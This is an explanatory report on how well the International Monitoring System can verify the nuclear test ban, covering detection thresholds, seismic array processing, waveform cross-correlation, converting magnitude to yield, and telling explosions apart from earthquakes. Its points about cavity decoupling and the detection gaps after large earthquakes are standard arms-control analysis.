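# How well the nuclear test ban can be verified, and what counts as enough when monitoring AI capabilities

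## The treaty, its monitoring network and the meaning of a detection threshold

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) forbids nuclear explosions of any size, for any purpose. It opened for signature in September 1996, after states had set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in half a century. The treaty has still not entered into force, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna already runs a worldwide network of sensors to watch for violations.

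The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, but every sensor has a detection threshold, below which the tremor, sound or radioactive gas from an explosion is lost in the background. In a statement that the CTBTO (2026) published on 17 February, its Executive Secretary, Robert Floyd, put the network's present threshold at a yield of about 500 tonnes. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount, and 500 tonnes is roughly a thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A five-tonne nuclear explosion would also violate the treaty. Experts have argued since the 1990s about whether a state could hide a test that small, and how much it would matter if one did.

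### The ban and its legal status

Article I, as printed in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), commits each party not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Each party must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its control, and must not encourage or take part in them elsewhere. The article gives no figure for yield, but the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France read it as a ban on any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction, a reading known as "zero yield".

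The United Nations General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 158 votes to 3, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball for the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for the ban. Support has since become close to universal. Tonga's ratification on 7 July 2026 brought the totals to 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026).

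Those totals do not bring the treaty into force, because all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 must ratify it. It takes effect 180 days after the last of them does so. Nine of the 44 have no current ratification. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed the treaty, but India, North Korea and Pakistan have not. Russia ratified it but later withdrew its ratification, and the United States Senate voted it down in 1999. Seven of the nine have nuclear weapons, which leaves Britain and France as the only nuclear-armed states with current ratifications.

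The organization in Vienna is therefore legally a Preparatory Commission, which the signatories set up in November 1996 to build the verification system and have it ready. Its budget was about $139 million in 2025. Its sensors operate and it sends their data to governments, but it cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site. The testing moratorium that the largest nuclear powers have kept since the 1990s is under strain. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both countries deny.

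### The monitoring network

When complete, the International Monitoring System (IMS) will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories, a total of 337 facilities in 89 countries. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes how much of it had been built by the end of 2025.

| Facility | What it records | Planned | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary seismic stations | Ground motion, sent to Vienna continuously | 50 | 45 |
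| Auxiliary seismic stations | Ground motion, sent on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide stations | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80 | 73 |
| Radionuclide laboratories | Samples from the radionuclide stations | 16 | 14 |
| Total | | 337 | 307 |

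The total was still 307 in July 2026. Of the 28 uncertified stations, eight were finished and two were under construction. Contracts for five more were being negotiated, and work on the other 13 had not started.

Certification means that a station has met the technical specifications, but a certified station may not be working today. When stations are out of action, the network is less sensitive, at least in their regions. All 11 hydroacoustic stations are certified, yet at the end of 2025 the main cable for the northern half of the Diego Garcia station, in the Indian Ocean, was awaiting repair. During that year the CTBTO also made 18 urgent purchases for stations that were out of action or close to it. The treaty makes each host country pay for the upkeep of its auxiliary seismic stations, and some developing countries have struggled to do so. Money is also getting tighter. By the end of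 2025 the CTBTO had collected 84 percent of that year's dues in dollars, compared with 95 percent a year earlier.

States do not have to rely on the IMS alone. Many have their own monitoring and intelligence systems, known as national technical means, which include satellites and seismic stations. The American system for detecting nuclear explosions is run by an Air Force centre and is decades older than the treaty. The US National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) explained that the IMS has to cover the whole world more or less equally, while a state can point its own instruments at the countries, and even the test sites, that worry it. However, the IMS can put stations in places that would never admit an American one. Universities and earthquake agencies also run thousands of seismometers for their own purposes.

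National systems also miss things. In 1977, American intelligence overlooked apparent preparations for an underground test in South Africa's Kalahari desert until the Soviet Union alerted the United States.

### From a signal to a judgement

When something shakes the ground in a remote mountain range, the first step is to detect the signal at each station separately. Software at the International Data Centre (IDC), the CTBTO's processing centre in Vienna, searches each station's recording for a signal that stands out from the noise and logs its arrival time.

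One arrival means little, because a passing truck can produce one. In the second step, association, the software looks for arrivals at different stations that could have come from a common source, which seismologists call an event. In the third step, location, it uses the arrival times and known wave speeds to estimate where and when the event happened. An ellipse on the map shows how far off the estimated place may be.

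These automatic steps run several times as more data come in. Graham and Le Bras report in *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics* that the first list of events appears an hour and a half behind real time and the second four hours behind. Analysts then check and correct the results and issue the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which in the system's early years came out three to five days after the events. In 2025 the signatories' technical working group approved a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, to produce the results that analysts start from. It uses Bayesian statistics to analyze the whole network's recordings together.

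The bulletin also gives each seismic event a magnitude. Body-wave magnitude, written mb, measures the size of an event from waves that have travelled through the Earth's interior. The scale is logarithmic, so an increase of one unit means ground motion ten times as large, and an increase of 0.3 means a doubling. Estimating an explosion's yield from its magnitude requires knowledge of the rock and of how the explosive sat in it. The United States and the Soviet Union disputed that conversion for years after they agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons (kt), equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT. They eventually settled it for their respective test sites by cooperating closely.

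The next step is screening, an automatic attempt to set aside events that are clearly natural or otherwise not nuclear. *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, by Villagrán, Mialle and Graham of the data centre's staff, sets out the rules and 25 years of results. The program scores an event on its depth, the balance between two kinds of seismic wave and, where there are data, its signal in the ocean. If any score is positive, the program screens the event out. If it cannot compute any score, it labels the event "insufficient data". The centre also calculates a fourth score, from seismic waves recorded at closer range, but does not use it because doing so might cause the program to discard a real explosion.

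In a typical year, screening removes about 32 percent of events. Another 19 percent have insufficient data, and 14 percent are tested but not screened out. The remaining 35 percent are not tested because they are below magnitude 3.5, the program's minimum. The bulletin for 2024 listed 34,849 events. On that year's percentages, about 5,000 were tested and stayed in, while some 13,000 were too small to be considered. Nearly all these events are presumably earthquakes or mine blasts, so staying in is not evidence of a nuclear test. But the routine procedure does not screen the smallest events, and a hidden test would most likely be among them. Few governments seem to rely on the screening anyway, since the reviewed bulletin has 117 subscriptions and the screened version has 15.

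At this point the work passes from the CTBTO to governments. The CTBTO (2025) says its stations' mission is to produce data, which go to the states so that they can verify compliance. The data centre may give a state expert technical advice about a particular event, if the state wants it. Each state decides what the event was (identification) and who was responsible (attribution).

Locating an underground test usually identifies the state responsible, because the shaft or tunnel and much of the radioactive debris remain in a particular state's territory. A bomb exploded on a ship in mid-ocean would be much harder to attribute, even if many stations recorded it. The National Academy of Sciences also considered a state testing its device on another state's territory. The physical evidence would then point to the host, and only intelligence or the host's help would be likely to reveal the state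 that designed the device.

### What a threshold measures

A detection threshold is the size at which an explosion has a chosen probability, usually 90 percent, of being detected by the network. If the same explosion were repeated many times at the same place, the network would detect some of the repeats and miss the rest, because wind and ocean waves make the ground noisier on some days than on others and stations sometimes go offline. The share detected would be close to zero for a very small explosion and close to 100 percent for a large one, rising steeply in between.

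A common way to draw the curve is

P(m) = Φ((m − m₅₀) / σ)

where P(m) is the chance of detecting an event of magnitude m, m₅₀ is the magnitude with an even chance of detection, σ says how gradual the climb is, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the S-shaped curve that belongs to the familiar bell curve. The 90 percent threshold then lies at m₅₀ + 1.28σ. Take m₅₀ = 3.2 and σ = 0.2, numbers chosen only for illustration. The threshold comes out at about 3.46, but an event of magnitude 3.1, well below it, still has a 31 percent chance of detection. Five such events, if the chances are independent, give an 84 percent probability that the network catches at least one. (They may not be independent. A site whose rock weakens the signal on the way to the nearest stations will weaken it every time.)

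A state that wants to cheat therefore cannot treat the published threshold as a safe limit. It needs a high probability of escaping detection, which requires a much smaller explosion. Monitors want a high probability of detection, so the two sides can look at the same curve and choose quite different sizes as the one that matters.

A threshold also means little without a stated place, detection probability and network. Floyd's 500 tonnes is a round figure for the whole world, with no stated probability. A threshold in tonnes also depends on how the device is assumed to have been set off, normally packed tightly in rock. Setting off the same explosion in a large cavity would muffle it and lower its magnitude, so the threshold in tonnes would be higher even with the same sensors.

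Published assessments also mostly describe routine processing. When an event looks suspicious, analysts gather recordings from stations outside the IMS and apply slower, more thorough methods. According to the National Academy of Sciences, one or two events a year had needed such attention. They included the underwater explosions that accompanied the loss of a Russian submarine in the Barents Sea in August 2000.

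### Detecting, identifying and proving

A network can detect an explosion of a given size if it will probably register an event, with a time and a rough location. Identifying the explosion is harder, because the recordings must also be clear enough to rule out an earthquake. That takes a stronger signal or closer stations, so the identification threshold is normally higher than the detection threshold.

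According to Floyd's statement, the IMS registered two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, in western China on 22 June 2020. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and Floyd said that the data alone did not allow a confident assessment of their cause. The 500-tonne level in the same statement is a limit for identifying events "consistent with" nuclear test explosions. That does not establish that an event was nuclear, because a large chemical explosion can produce much the same seismic waves. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30: Reinforcing the Norm Against Testing* (2026), Kimball warned that the IMS may be unable to tell whether a suspicious low-yield event was a nuclear explosion, a chemical explosion or an earthquake.

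Proving a violation requires still more. The accuser has to show that the explosion was nuclear, which generally requires radioactive evidence, and that a particular state was responsible, and then has to convince other governments. A state's own intelligence may convince its leaders but nobody else, particularly if they won't reveal how they got it. That was part of the reason for building the IMS. The National Academy of Sciences noted that by the mid-1990s other countries no longer wanted to depend on the nuclear powers' systems, chiefly the American one, and asked for data open to all parties.

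The treaty's strongest means of settling a dispute is an on-site inspection, which can happen only after the treaty enters into force. An inspection also needs the approval of the organization's Executive Council, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026), and that council will not exist until the nine missing states ratify the treaty.

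## How seismic stations detect a small underground explosion

An underground test hides the flash of the explosion and most of its radioactive debris, but it shakes the surrounding rock, and the shaking can travel thousands of kilometres. Seismometers are therefore the main way to detect underground tests. The smallest test they can detect depends mostly on how close the stations are and how quiet the ground is beneath them.

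### Near and distant waves

An explosion pushes outward on the rock in every direction. The push travels as a P-wave (P for primary), in which the ground moves back and forth along the wave's path. In an S-wave (S for secondary), which travels at about 60 percent of the P-wave's speed, the ground moves from side to side. Earthquakes generate S-waves efficiently, while explosions put more of their energy into P-waves. The first sign of a test is therefore normally a P-wave.

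Seismic waves that reach a distant station, called teleseismic waves, travel deep into the Earth and come back up. They weaken little between about 2,500 and 9,000 km from their source, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). This made them ideal for monitoring a large country from outside its borders, and the United States relied on them for most of its monitoring of foreign tests until 1987. But the teleseismic waves from an explosion of less than a kiloton can be too weak for a single station to detect.

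Regional waves travel through the crust and the top of the mantle, and stations record them up to about 1,600 km away. Within 1,200 km of a shallow explosion, they are usually larger than the teleseismic waves recorded beyond 1,800 km, and they keep high frequencies that the teleseismic waves lose. The crust distorts them, though, and varies so much from place to place that seismologists have to study each region before they can interpret its waves properly. The National Research Council found that regional data had improved sensitivity by as much as ten times in many continental areas.

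The test site at Semipalatinsk, in eastern Kazakhstan, shows how much difference this makes. The Soviet Union carried out 340 underground tests there between 1961 and 1989, and Western seismologists documented most of them from distant stations. After the Soviet Union broke up, archives of regional recordings from Central Asia became available, and researchers found tests in them that the public Western lists had missed. The National Academy of Sciences put the number at 26, most of them below a kiloton. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards counted 31 in *A Study of Small Magnitude Seismic Events During 1961–1989* (2001).

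The researchers began with 61 tests that had no published location. They excluded 15 with yields below one tonne, which were too small to record at ordinary regional distances, and 13 that had gone off at almost the same moment as another test. They found 31 of the remaining 33 in records from stations mostly 500 to 1,500 km away. Some of those stations stood on rock so quiet that their instruments could magnify ground motion a million times. On 29 January 1971, one of them recorded a test 720 km away that was missing from the standard Western lists, with a signal at least 150 times as strong as the noise.

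Khalturin and colleagues also estimated the magnitude at which half the tests went unreported. It was about mb 4.28 for a worldwide catalogue compiled mainly from distant stations and about 3.25 for the regional stations, a tenfold difference in ground motion. The regional figure comes from the first stage of their work, before they knew the dates of the tests. Russia then published the dates, which helped them find 12 of the smallest tests.

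Distant stations could sometimes detect much smaller explosions than the catalogue included. When seismologists knew the time of a test, the NORSAR array in Norway could detect signals from Semipalatinsk down to about mb 3.3. But a single station locates explosions poorly. Khalturin and colleagues used a handful of regional stations to locate 17 small tests with an average error of about 5 km.

Looking for weaker signals can lead researchers to mistake other events for nuclear tests. In the 1980s two American researchers, Lynn Sykes and Steven Ruggi, used faint distant signals to find six small Soviet tests that nobody had reported in the open literature. They also listed 39 other events as nuclear tests, but 38 were chemical explosions and one was an earthquake.

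### Finding a signal in the noise

The IDC's standard detector keeps two running averages of the ground's motion at each station, a short-term one that tracks current motion and a long-term one that tracks the background. When a wave arrives, the short-term average jumps first. If the ratio of the short-term to the long-term average passes a preset value, the software logs an arrival. Lowering that value catches weaker signals but also more noise, such as vibrations from passing trucks.

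Kitov (2026) points out in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that the detector works on a signal of any shape. This makes it robust, but it therefore ignores information that could separate a weak signal from the noise. Filtering recovers some of that information. The IDC runs the detector on several overlapping frequency bands between 0.8 and 6 hertz, because a signal that is invisible in the full recording may stand out in the band where the noise is weakest.

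An array improves matters further. It is a group of seismometers, typically between 5 and 30 spread over several square kilometres, that operate as one station. A wave from a particular direction reaches each sensor at a slightly different time. The software shifts the recordings to cancel those delays and adds them together. With N sensors the signal becomes N times as large, while random noise, which differs from sensor to sensor and partly cancels, grows only by the square root of N. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves by

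N / √N = √N

In theory, combining the signals from sixteen sensors improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of four, equivalent to 0.6 magnitude units. Doubling that improvement would take 64 sensors. Real arrays achieve less because the noise at neighbouring sensors is never wholly independent and the waves do not arrive with exactly the predicted delays. The delays also show which direction the wave came from and roughly how far away the source was.

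*Detection Capability of IMS Primary and Auxiliary Seismic Stations* (2009), from the Norwegian institute NORSAR, ranked the stations on ten years of data. For distant events, the best stations were all arrays except for a single station in the Central African Republic, which had sent no data since January 2003. Two arrays in central Australia came first. They have many sensors, quiet surroundings and rock that carries waves well. Some very wide arrays did much worse on regional waves, because high-frequency signals change shape between sensors that are far apart and no longer reinforce each other when added together.

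### The three-station rule

Seismologists usually need arrivals at three or more stations to calculate a location with a stated margin of error. The IDC's rules for its Reviewed Event Bulletin therefore require each event to have arrivals at three or more primary stations. Each type of arrival also carries a weight, and the weights for an event must add up to more than 4.5.

Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2025), in *Influence of Event Definition Criteria (EDC) on IDC SHI products*, measured what the rule leaves out. In 2024 the IDC's analysts located 47,553 events, about 12,700 more than entered the bulletin. The share of analysts' events that fail the rule has risen from 4.5 percent in 2002 to about 26.5 percent in recent years, as more stations have come into operation and the software has improved. Many of the excluded events are presumably real, since an analyst has examined each of them.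 (The rule is hardest to meet for events that only infrasound or hydroacoustic stations recorded.)

Nikolova and Spiliopoulos, who work for Australia's geological agency, proposed accepting events with two primary stations and a weight above 3.5, provided that the error ellipse covers less than 10,000 square kilometres. This would increase the number of events by 10 to 17 percent. Their locations could be very rough, though, with error ellipses nearly ten times the 1,000 square kilometres that the treaty allows for an on-site inspection.

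The network's threshold is therefore partly a choice about how much agreement between stations to require. Signals too weak to meet the rule remain in the archive. According to the National Academy of Sciences, 40 percent or more of each day's detections at the data centre's prototype were never assigned to an event, mostly because they came from events too small for three stations to record. A government that suspects a test at a particular place on a particular day can search these unassigned detections.

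### Calculating the threshold of a network

To calculate what the network can detect, seismologists start with a possible explosion site and the noise at one station. They know roughly how P-waves weaken with distance, so they can work out the magnitude at which a signal from the site would just equal the noise. A detection needs a signal about three times as strong as the noise, so they add about 0.5 to that magnitude to get the station's threshold for the site. They do the same for every station, then find the smallest magnitude that at least three stations would detect with 90 percent probability. They repeat the calculation for points all over the globe to produce a contour map of these magnitudes.

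Suppose five stations each have an independent 80 percent chance of detecting an explosion. The probability that at least three detect it is 94 percent. If one station fails, the probability drops to 82 percent, and the explosion falls below the network's 90 percent threshold.

Losing a station matters much less where good arrays remain. NORSAR's *Estimating global and regional IMS detection capability* (2002) compared the 35 primary stations installed by July 2001 with the planned network of 49. The smaller network's average detection threshold was only 0.06 magnitude units higher, because most of the sensitive arrays were already running, but in parts of southwest Asia it was almost 0.5 higher.

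Thresholds also change from minute to minute. *Interactive Event Detection Assessment of the International Monitoring System* (Kværna, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the IDC recalculates them every ten seconds from the measured noise. Large earthquakes raise them most, because their waves hide weaker signals at the stations. An earthquake off Peru in July 2001 raised the threshold by more than one magnitude unit across South America and nearby areas, and by almost two near its source. After the magnitude 8.8 Kamchatka earthquake of July 2025, the network was much less sensitive around the epicentre for several hours. A state could in principle fire a small device during such a period, but it would have to keep the device ready and wait for an earthquake that nobody can predict.

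The same calculation can put an upper limit on the size of an explosion that no station detected. India announced that it had conducted two sub-kiloton tests on 13 May 1998. Regional stations had recorded its test of 11 May clearly, in one case with a signal more than 1,000 times the noise, but they recorded nothing on the 13th. The National Academy of Sciences concluded that any signals must have been at least 500 times weaker than those of the first test, a difference of 2.7 magnitude units. Kværna and colleagues want the IDC to calculate such limits routinely, which would help when one state accuses another of a test that is missing from the bulletin.

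### Calculated thresholds and actual catalogues

The best-known maps of what the network can detect come from the National Academies, whose 2002 report projected that the completed network would detect explosions of 30 to 60 tonnes in hard rock across most of Europe, Asia and northern Africa. A National Research Council map shows the network in late 2007, when 38 primary stations were sending data. The 90 percent detection threshold was mb 3.8 or lower everywhere, and 3.4 in Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America. Coverage was poorest in the southern oceans. Completing the network would lower the threshold by 0.1 or 0.2 in Asia, much of Africa and the Indian Ocean.

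Such a map assumes that the software and analysts make good use of every detectable signal. One way to check it is to count how many earthquakes from an existing catalogue each station recorded. In the 2009 study, NORSAR did this for an array in northern Norway and earthquakes in one part of China, more than 6,000 km away. Using only the earthquakes that the array had detected gave a threshold of magnitude 3.55. That estimate is too low, because small earthquakes enter the sample only when the noise is unusually low or the path unusually good. Including the missed earthquakes raised the threshold to 3.67, the magnitude at which this one station has an even chance of detecting an earthquake.

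Pennington and Price, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, extended the idea to the whole network in *Empirical Evaluation of the International Monitoring Systems Detection Capability*. They used the catalogue of the International Seismological Centre, which includes many earthquakes that the IDC missed. The earthquakes date from 2004 to September 2015, according to their conference abstract, *Evaluation of the International Monitoring Systems Detection Capability* (2025). For each station, they calculated the share of earthquakes recorded at each magnitude and distance, then combined the stations under the three-station rule. The network had a 90 percent probability of detection at magnitude 4.0 and above in most parts of the world.

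Adding the auxiliary stations barely lowered the threshold where it was highest, because the IDC uses primary stations to find an event and only then requests auxiliary data to refine its location. Pennington and Price would expect a larger gain if analysts picked signals from the auxiliary stations as they do from the primary ones. They also consider their estimate conservative, because published catalogues omit many signals that stations recorded.

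A third check uses only the IDC's own bulletin. Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. Worldwide, there are roughly 21 a day above mb 4 and 210 above mb 3. If a catalogue contains fewer small events than this pattern predicts, it is missing some. Kitov examined more than 5,000 events from 2003 to 2025 in a region that includes China's Lop Nor test site, and estimated that the bulletin is complete only down to about mb 4.0, whereas the calculated threshold for Asia was 3.4. At least part of that gap probably arises after the signals reach Vienna, during association and review, and better processing could narrow it without new stations.

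### From magnitude to yield

The usual formula for converting a threshold in magnitude into tonnes is

mb = a + b log₁₀(Y)

where Y is the yield in kilotons of a fully coupled explosion, one packed tightly in rock. The constant a depends on how well the region's rock transmits P-waves. For Semipalatinsk, Lop Nor and northern India, the National Research Council gives a = 4.45 and b = 0.75. For the American test site in Nevada, where the rock absorbs more of the signal, a is 4.05. The same magnitude therefore implies a larger explosion in Nevada than in Kazakhstan.

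The slope b would be 1 if every device went off at the same depth. But testers bury larger devices deeper to contain them, and a deeper explosion converts less of its energy into seismic waves, which lowers the slope to 0.75 for yields above about a kiloton. Using that slope for tiny explosions would imply that testers bury them at very shallow depths, which is unlikely. Below mb 4, the National Research Council therefore uses a slope of 1, which gives a larger, more cautious yield estimate for any given magnitude.

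| Yield | mb with a = 4.45, b = 0.75 | mb with a = 4.45, b = 1 | mb with a = 4.05, b = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 kt | 4.45 | 4.45 | 4.05 |
| 500 tonnes | 4.22 | 4.15 | 3.75 |
| 100 tonnes | 3.70 | 3.45 | 3.05 |
| 10 tonnes | 2.95 | 2.45 | 2.05 |

Russia has announced the yields of 27 tests at Semipalatinsk, which can be used to check the formula. The *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program*, an online supplement to the study by Khalturin and colleagues, lists them with their magnitudes. A test of 3.8 kt in December 1974 had a magnitude of 4.887, which the formula with the 0.75 slope converts to 3.8 kt. But the formula gives about 256 kt for a February 1966 test with an announced yield of 125 kt, and 2.4 kt for a 4 kt test that May. So an estimate for one explosion can be wrong by a factor of two, even at a site seismologists know well. Over many tests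 the errors tend to cancel. Khalturin and colleagues found that their estimated yearly totals were within 10 percent of the announced ones for most of the last ten years of testing.

There is less evidence for small yields. One of the announced tests, in April 1971, had a yield of 230 tonnes and a magnitude of about 3.8 or 3.9, depending on the estimate. The two slopes predict 3.97 and 3.81. The material around the device can affect the magnitude much more than the choice of slope affects the prediction. Compared with an explosion in hard rock, one in clay or water can produce the same magnitude with a tenth of the yield or less, while one in soft rock may need ten times the yield or more, according to the National Academy of Sciences.

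### The detection curve in tonnes

The formula can also convert the S-shaped detection curve from magnitudes to yields. With an illustrative spread (σ) of 0.2 magnitude units, the magnitudes with a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance of detection are 2 × 1.28 × 0.2 = 0.51 units apart. At a slope of 0.75, that difference corresponds to a factor of about 4.8 in yield. A network with a 90 percent chance of detecting 500 tonnes would then have a 50 percent chance of detecting about 230 tonnes and a 10 percent chance of detecting about 100 tonnes. At a slope of 1, the factor would be about 3.3.

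The spread for a single station is wider, and NORSAR used 0.35 in its study of the Norwegian array. But the three-station rule makes a network's curve steeper than the curves for its stations. If five identical stations each have a spread of 0.35 and detect explosions independently, the chance that at least three detect an explosion rises from 10 to 90 percent over about 0.48 magnitude units. A single curve with a spread of 0.19 is about as steep. Real stations are not identical, and an unusual explosion can produce weak signals at all of them, so the true curve for a network is probably somewhat flatter.

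### Comparing a new signal with an old one

The standard detector ignores the shape of a signal. Waveform cross-correlation uses it. Two explosions or earthquakes at nearly the same place send waves through the same rock to the same station, so their recordings have nearly the same wiggles, even if one is much smaller. An analyst can take the recording of an earlier event, called the master event, and slide it along new data in search of a match. At each moment the software calculates

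C = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² × Σ yᵢ²)

where the x values are the old recording and the y values are the new one. C is 1 if the shapes match exactly and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. It does not depend on the size of either signal, so a tiny explosion can match a large one.

In *Waveform cross correlation for seismic monitoring of underground nuclear explosions*, three CTBTO scientists, Bobrov, Kitov and Rozhkov (2013), used templates of about five seconds from each sensor in an array. They averaged the correlation coefficient, C, over the sensors and required the absolute value of the average to exceed 0.2. To check that a match stood out from its surroundings, they also compared the usual short-term and long-term averages of C, taken over 0.8 and 20 seconds. The method could find signals only 0.7 times as strong as the noise, which an analyst would have little hope of seeing in the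 ordinary recording.

Cross-correlation reduced the smallest detectable amplitude by a factor of two to three compared with the IDC's standard processing. Bobrov and colleagues equated this to 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units and about twice as many detected events. (Kitov later described a tenfold reduction in the threshold.) In one trial, Bobrov and colleagues searched for the aftershocks of a small earthquake in the North Atlantic. The bulletin listed 38, and the method found all of them and 26 more. Using a single master event of magnitude 4.25, it found 54 of the 64. But aftershocks are an easy case because they are clustered together and provide plenty of templates.

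The method depends on an earlier event close to the new one. According to Kitov, the two must be within several kilometres of each other for a station at regional distance, although tens of kilometres may be acceptable for a very distant station. More than 95 percent of the events the IDC has located come from a few small areas, so most of the Earth's surface lacks good templates. The method is therefore most useful at a site where a state has already tested. Using earlier explosions as templates, seismologists have estimated detection thresholds between mb 2.5 and 3.0 at North Korea's test site, equivalent to yields of roughly 10 to 35 tonnes. They would lack such nearby templates if a state moved its testing to a new and geologically quiet area.

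Bobrov and colleagues tried to fill the gaps by copying one excellent master event to points several hundred kilometres away and adjusting the delays between sensors for each new position. Among aftershocks of a great earthquake off Sumatra in 2012, the copies performed about as well as real master events. That area has many earthquakes with similar waveforms, so an explosion in a quiet region would be a harder test. The IDC's reviewed bulletin does not yet include the extra events that cross-correlation finds.

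### Why the published thresholds differ

Published detection thresholds for fully coupled explosions range from a kiloton down to a few tonnes, mostly because they apply to different places and stations.

| Yield | Magnitude | What the figure covers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 kt | | Informal aim when governments planned the IMS | National Academy of Sciences |
| About 500 tonnes | | IMS worldwide, 2026 | CTBTO |
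| 220 or 560 tonnes | 3.8 | Whole world, primary stations in 2007 | National Research Council |
| 90 or 220 tonnes | 3.4 | Asia, Europe and North Africa, primary stations in 2007 | National Research Council |
| About 20 tonnes | 2.8 | Regional monitoring of countries that concern the United States | National Research Council |
| About 5 tonnes | 2.2 | Monitoring at a test site | National Research Council |

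Where the table gives two yields, the lower one applies to rock that transmits seismic waves well, as in North Korea and most of Russia. The higher one applies to rock that absorbs them, as in Iran.

The kiloton figure dates from a time when nearly all experience was with teleseismic waves. Planners expected regional waves to work better at low yields but could not yet show by how much. The 20-tonne figure is for stations closer to the places of interest, including some outside the IMS. Monitoring down to five tonnes would require instruments at the test site, which the National Research Council considered for future bilateral agreements separate from the treaty. The actual capabilities of the American system are secret.

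Floyd has not explained how the CTBTO arrived at 500 tonnes. The figure is close to the 560 tonnes that the National Research Council calculated for places where monitoring is least sensitive and the rock is unfavourable, so it may be a limit the organization is prepared to defend everywhere. His wording has also varied. In its statement of 6 February, the CTBTO (2026) said the IMS could detect nuclear tests of 500 tonnes or more, but in its statement of 17 February it said the IMS could identify them. When asked about smaller explosions that April, Floyd told reporters that his organization was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw.

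## How an explosion is told apart from an earthquake or a mine blast

To find a nuclear test in the IDC's bulletin, a government has to rule out thousands of earthquakes and mine blasts. In an earthquake, one block of rock slides past another along a fault, usually kilometres underground, whereas an explosion starts in a small chamber near the surface. Seismologists tell the two apart using measurements called discriminants.

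### Depth and location

A seismic event clearly deeper than any well, such as one 20 km underground, must be an earthquake, because nobody can set off a bomb that deep. Most underground nuclear tests took place less than 1.5 km down, and the deepest at about 4 km, according to *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* (Sykes, 1997). The deepest wells reach about 10 km, apart from one 13 km borehole.

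Seismologists can measure depth from an echo. Some of the energy travels up from the source, reflects off the Earth's surface and follows the first P-wave to the station. The delay is roughly

delay = 2h / v

where h is the depth and v is the speed of P-waves in the rock above. At 6 km per second, a source 24 km down gives a delay of about 8 seconds. A source 1 km down gives a third of a second, and the echo merges with the first wave. Arrays are especially useful for picking out the echoes of events below about mb 4.5. Without an echo, analysts have to infer the depth from arrival times, which usually requires a station nearby. A shallow depth also proves little, because many earthquakes are shallow.

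Location can be just as decisive. About 70 percent of earthquakes happen under the ocean, where drilling a hole deep enough for a bomb is impractical in most places. A bomb in the water itself would make a very loud sound, so if the hydroacoustic stations don't detect one, the event was an earthquake. On land, location mainly shows how unusual an event is. Iran averages about one magnitude 4 earthquake a week, while North Korea has one every few years.

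### Surface waves and body waves

Surface waves travel along the Earth's surface, and at distant stations each one takes about 20 seconds to pass. Seismologists measure their size as the surface-wave magnitude, Ms. A shallow earthquake typically produces surface waves six to eight times as large as an explosion with the same mb, a difference of 0.8 or 0.9 magnitude units. The usual explanation is that fault slip covers a larger area and lasts longer than an explosion, and its shearing motion adds to the slow surface waves. But seismologists do not fully understand the physics. According to *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion*, the first three North Korean tests had a higher Ms than other explosions of similar mb.

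One station can measure Ms, and more stations make the result more reliable, up to a point. Slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory set out a test that, in its simplest form, is

Z = (Ms − mb − μ) / √(τ² + σ²/n)

where μ is the difference expected from an explosion, n is the number of stations, σ is the noise at each station and τ is the error that all the stations share, for example because nobody knows the source's depth. If τ is 0.2 and σ is 0.3 (illustrative values), the uncertainty is 0.36 with one station and 0.22 with nine. It can never fall below 0.2.

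The method usually stops working a little below mb 4, because the surface waves are then too weak for distant stations to detect. In rock like that at Lop Nor, mb 4 corresponds to a fully coupled explosion of about 350 tonnes.

### P-waves and S-waves at high frequency

For smaller events, the best way to tell an explosion from an earthquake is the ratio of P-wave to S-wave amplitude at a regional station, which is higher for explosions. The difference is clearest at frequencies above about 3 hertz. An analyst filters the recording to a band such as 6 to 8 hertz, divides the P-wave amplitude by the S-wave amplitude, corrects for distance and compares the result with those from earlier events in the same region.

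This method works down to about magnitude 3 in many regions, equivalent to an explosion of roughly 35 tonnes in good rock. The National Research Council reported that it identified every event near Lop Nor in the IDC's bulletin from 2000 to 2008 as an earthquake, down to magnitude 3.4. The ratios for six known nuclear tests there were consistently higher than those for most, but not all, earthquakes.

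With distant stations, an event must be about half a magnitude unit larger to be identified than to be detected, which means about three times the yield. With regional stations the gap can disappear, because one station with a clear recording can be enough to measure the ratio. That station needs an archive of earlier events for comparison, and the rock must transmit S-waves well. In parts of the Middle East, the rock absorbs so much of the S-wave that identification still requires a larger event than detection.

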